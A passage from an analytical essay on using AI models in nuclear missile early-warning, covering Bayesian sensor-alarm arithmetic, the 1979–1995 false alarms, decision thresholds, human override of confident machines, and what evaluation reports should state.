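Waiting can also bring better evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who can warn now or wait for another signal, and who treats a warning as missed if it comes too late to be useful. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) gives a timetable for a land-based missile attack in which American warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence at four minutes, when they have only satellite data. Radars detect the warheads at about ten minutes. Waiting about six minutes therefore adds a second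 kind of evidence, but a missile from a nearby submarine might not leave that much time.

### Two sensors and one fault

Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given half-hour is one in a million, roughly equivalent to Laplace's 1.3% a year. Each of two sensors detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 half-hours. Both sensors now report an attack.

A trillion half-hours would contain a million attacks. If the sensors fail independently, both would detect 902,500 of those attacks, and both would give a false alarm in about a million other half-hours. The chance that an alarm from both sensors is real is therefore 902,500 in about 1.9 million, or 47%.

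Now suppose a shared fault triggers both sensors in one of every 10,000 half-hours. That adds 100 million false double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm signals a real attack falls to 902,500 in about 102 million, or 0.9%.

| What reports an attack | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.09% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 47% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 0.9% |
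| Three sensors with the same shared fault | 0.85% |
| Two with a shared fault, plus a third that is free of it | 89% |

At 47%, launching would be worthwhile only if waiting through a real attack were slightly worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake. At 0.9%, waiting would have to be about 110 times worse.

A fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for older equipment. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, told two US senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. That is between one and two faults per 10,000 half-hours, though not every such fault would imitate two sensors at once. To show that joint false alarms occur in fewer than one in a million half-hours, the system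 would have to run for about 170 years without one.

AI models that read different sensors can still share a fault if they were trained on the same simulator. Suppose one company trains a model to read infrared satellite data and another trains one to read radar data, both using the same simulator, which includes every kind of missile but no scientific rockets. When scientists launch a research rocket, the satellite correctly records a hot exhaust plume and the radar correctly tracks a rising object, but both models classify it as a missile. In tests on that simulator, the models' failures would look independent, because the tests contain no scientific rockets either. Both models may also miss a real attack that opens with three missiles if every simulated attack opens with hundreds.

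### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed 250 Soviet missiles approaching, and then 2,200. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, blame a training tape that simulated all the signals of a first strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the source as test software that reached the live displays, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended when commanders looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. They never convened the conference that would have brought in President Carter.

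The simulated attack passed for a real one because its designers had meant it to look real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum *False Events* (1980) records a smaller mix-up in March 1980, when the system treated a simulated target as real during tests of a radar not yet in service. By that September, NORAD had opened a test site with no electrical connection to its headquarters. AI developers who produce convincing simulated attacks need to keep them just as separate from live warning systems.

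On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in the routine messages that NORAD sent to check its lines. Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Duty officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, and NORAD's commander confirmed it. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after his confirmation because the alert procedure was still running. Having both satellites and radars helped only because the command posts received some of the sensor data directly, without NORAD processing it first.

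Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service that year reported an American missile launch, then four more. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says the system gave the warning its "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of validating satellite warnings, put the odds at 50/50. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Ground radars showed no attack, according to the website Russia Matters. Petrov decided not to report an attack. According to Forden and colleagues, the likely cause of the warning was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Petrov's choice is consistent with the threshold formula, because someone who thinks an attack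 is as likely as not can still be right not to report it if a false report might start a war.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a rocket rising from Norway with instruments to study the northern lights. A computer compared its track with a stored database and misidentified it as a Trident, an American submarine missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews. The rocket was heading away from Russia, and Russian satellites almost certainly showed that no missiles had left the American silos.

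It is unclear who decided not to retaliate in 1995. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that President Yeltsin took part in the decision. In 2020 one of them, Podvig, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* that the alarm was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged a scene with Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase the next day.

Petrov dismissed an alarm because he thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. In 1995 a single rocket looked threatening because one high-altitude explosion could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack. Both assumptions about how a nuclear war would begin are reasonable, and a simulator's designers would have to choose between them without having seen such a war.

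PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* points out that in three of the four cases, the absence of a satellite warning settled whether an attack was under way. Blum and Paté-Cornell show, however, that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor was considerable evidence of an attack, which American analysts misread at the time.

### What designers can change

A model can report how much more likely the signals would be in an attack than without one, and leave the prior probability to officials. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, recommend acting when this likelihood ratio exceeds

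(1 − prior) × F / (prior × M).

Two sensors with a shared fault give a ratio of about 8,900. At a prior of one in a million, starting the bombers' engines requires a ratio of only about 100. Launching missiles, where F is 100 times M, requires a ratio of 100 million, and even two fully independent sensors give only about 900,000. If a severe crisis raised the prior to 1 in 1,000, the two sensors with a shared fault would indicate a 90% chance of attack, still below the 99% required for a launch.

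Keeping the two numbers apart also stops officials from counting the crisis twice, once in the model's answer and again in their own judgement. They still need a prior that suits the event. Standley and colleagues use about 9% a year for an attack on NATO, based on ordinary wars since 1816, but that is far too high for a nuclear first strike. The ratio also needs a ceiling, because if testers can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, no alarm from that model can support a ratio above 10,000, however confident its output.

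Designers can also let the model abstain, so that the case goes to people without a number to influence them. Those people need to know what to do next. If they treat every abstention as an alarm, abstentions will add to the false alarms. If they ignore abstentions, an attacker could feed the model strange data to make it abstain. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the crews of 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Testers should report abstentions in crises separately, because a model that abstains in every crisis is useless even though it makes no mistakes.

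To abstain at the right moments, the model must detect unfamiliar inputs. One common method measures how far a new input lies from the training cases and flags anything beyond a set distance. This would have helped little in most of the four false alarms. The 1979 software was designed to imitate an attack, the sunlight in 1983 resembled missile exhaust, and the Russian radars of 1995 couldn't distinguish the research rocket from a Trident. Only the erratic numbers of June 1980 would clearly have stood out. A real first strike might also look unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a false alarm.

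Confirmation from a sensor that detects a different physical signal is a stronger safeguard. American procedure requires evidence from both a satellite, which detects the heat of a launch, and a radar, which tracks the object. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a radar. Montoya and Kemp point out that neither sensor can tell whether a warhead is armed, and that an attacker who disabled the satellites would leave only radar evidence. If the system uses AI, at least one source of confirmation should also reach officers without passing through a model trained on the same simulator as the models that process the other sources.

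### Whether people correct a confident machine

The Cold War record is better than many accounts suggest. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, and none led to a launch. By the rule of three, the chance of a mistaken launch was below about 2% per conference. But only four of these conferences led to a more senior one, and four senior conferences without a launch are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

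The same record shows people following a display they had good reason to doubt. Three days after the chip's first false alarm, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officer had been told to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Strategic Air Command later told him to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting them, under most conditions.

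Other evidence is less encouraging. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had human operators. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people in a simulated cockpit sometimes followed a computer's wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other, accurate instruments. The Bavarian research institute bidt argues in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* that warning staff will have no time to check an AI system and "can only believe" it.

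That is too strong as a general rule, since Petrov and the American officers did disbelieve their machines. But they had evidence against the alarm, such as a blank sensor display or an implausibly small number of missiles. A model that merges all the evidence into one confident figure could hide such conflicts from the crew. Developers can measure the effect by giving trained crews a mixture of right and wrong alarms, with realistic deadlines, and counting how often they override each kind. Both counts are needed because a crew that overrides every alarm will also dismiss the real ones.

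### Whether AI should be used at all

In a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that faster analysis of flight paths and other data would give the president more time to think during a missile's half-hour flight. Paul Scharre, who had led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, replied that the lack of training data rules AI out of nuclear command. He expects a model to work well in peacetime, so that people come to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

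Scharre and Mineiro are partly talking about different tasks. Developers can check a model that calculates where a missile is going, because there is plenty of real data on launches. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and countries still test missiles. Developers have no such data for a model that judges whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war, so Scharre's objection holds for that task. Mineiro's extra minutes are helpful if leaders use them to look for contradicting evidence, but they don't improve the model's judgement.

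Both sides in the debate wanted a human to make the final decision. This is also where governments have made commitments:

- In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use.
- In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.
- Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers reports.

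Messmer would like all nine nuclear-armed states to join the Biden–Xi agreement or, failing that, to make their own statements. Delegating launch decisions has a precedent in Perimeter, a semi-automatic system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. It let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders to the missiles under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership.

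None of these commitments sets a standard for the quality of the advice. A president who ordered a launch because a model wrongly reported a 99% chance of attack would still be a human in the loop. Human control is a safeguard only if the people in control can tell when the model is likely to be wrong, which requires knowing how its developers built and tested it.

### What an evaluation report should state

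An evaluation report could also supply the evidence for the safety case that Matlin demands. It should state:

- the event, defined precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether it had happened, and whether the model gives a probability, a detection or a recommendation
- the base rate as a range, per year or per case, and who chose it
- where the training cases came from, who wrote the simulator's rules, and what share of the cases were attacks
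- which parts of the simulator testers compared with real data, and which parts nobody could check
- results on known kinds of event withheld from training, with the number of cases and the results of a control model
- rates of missed attacks and false alarms for each kind of input, with an upper bound wherever testers saw none
- how much the answers change when testers repeat a question, reword it or change the country
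- calibration on questions that have real answers, including how many of those questions had forecasts below 1%
- the highest likelihood ratio that the testing can support
- every sensor, dataset, simulator, supplier and communications line that two sources of warning share, with an estimate of how often a shared fault would trigger both
- how often the model abstains, in calm periods and in crises, and what officers must then do
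- the assumed harm from a false alarm and from a missed attack, who set those figures, and the resulting threshold for each action
- how often trained crews overrode the model when it was wrong and when it was right, under realistic deadlines
- who paid for the evaluation, and who has the authority to withdraw the model
- which changes to the model, the sensors or the opponent's forces would make the report out of date
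- which of its conclusions depend entirely on simulated attacks
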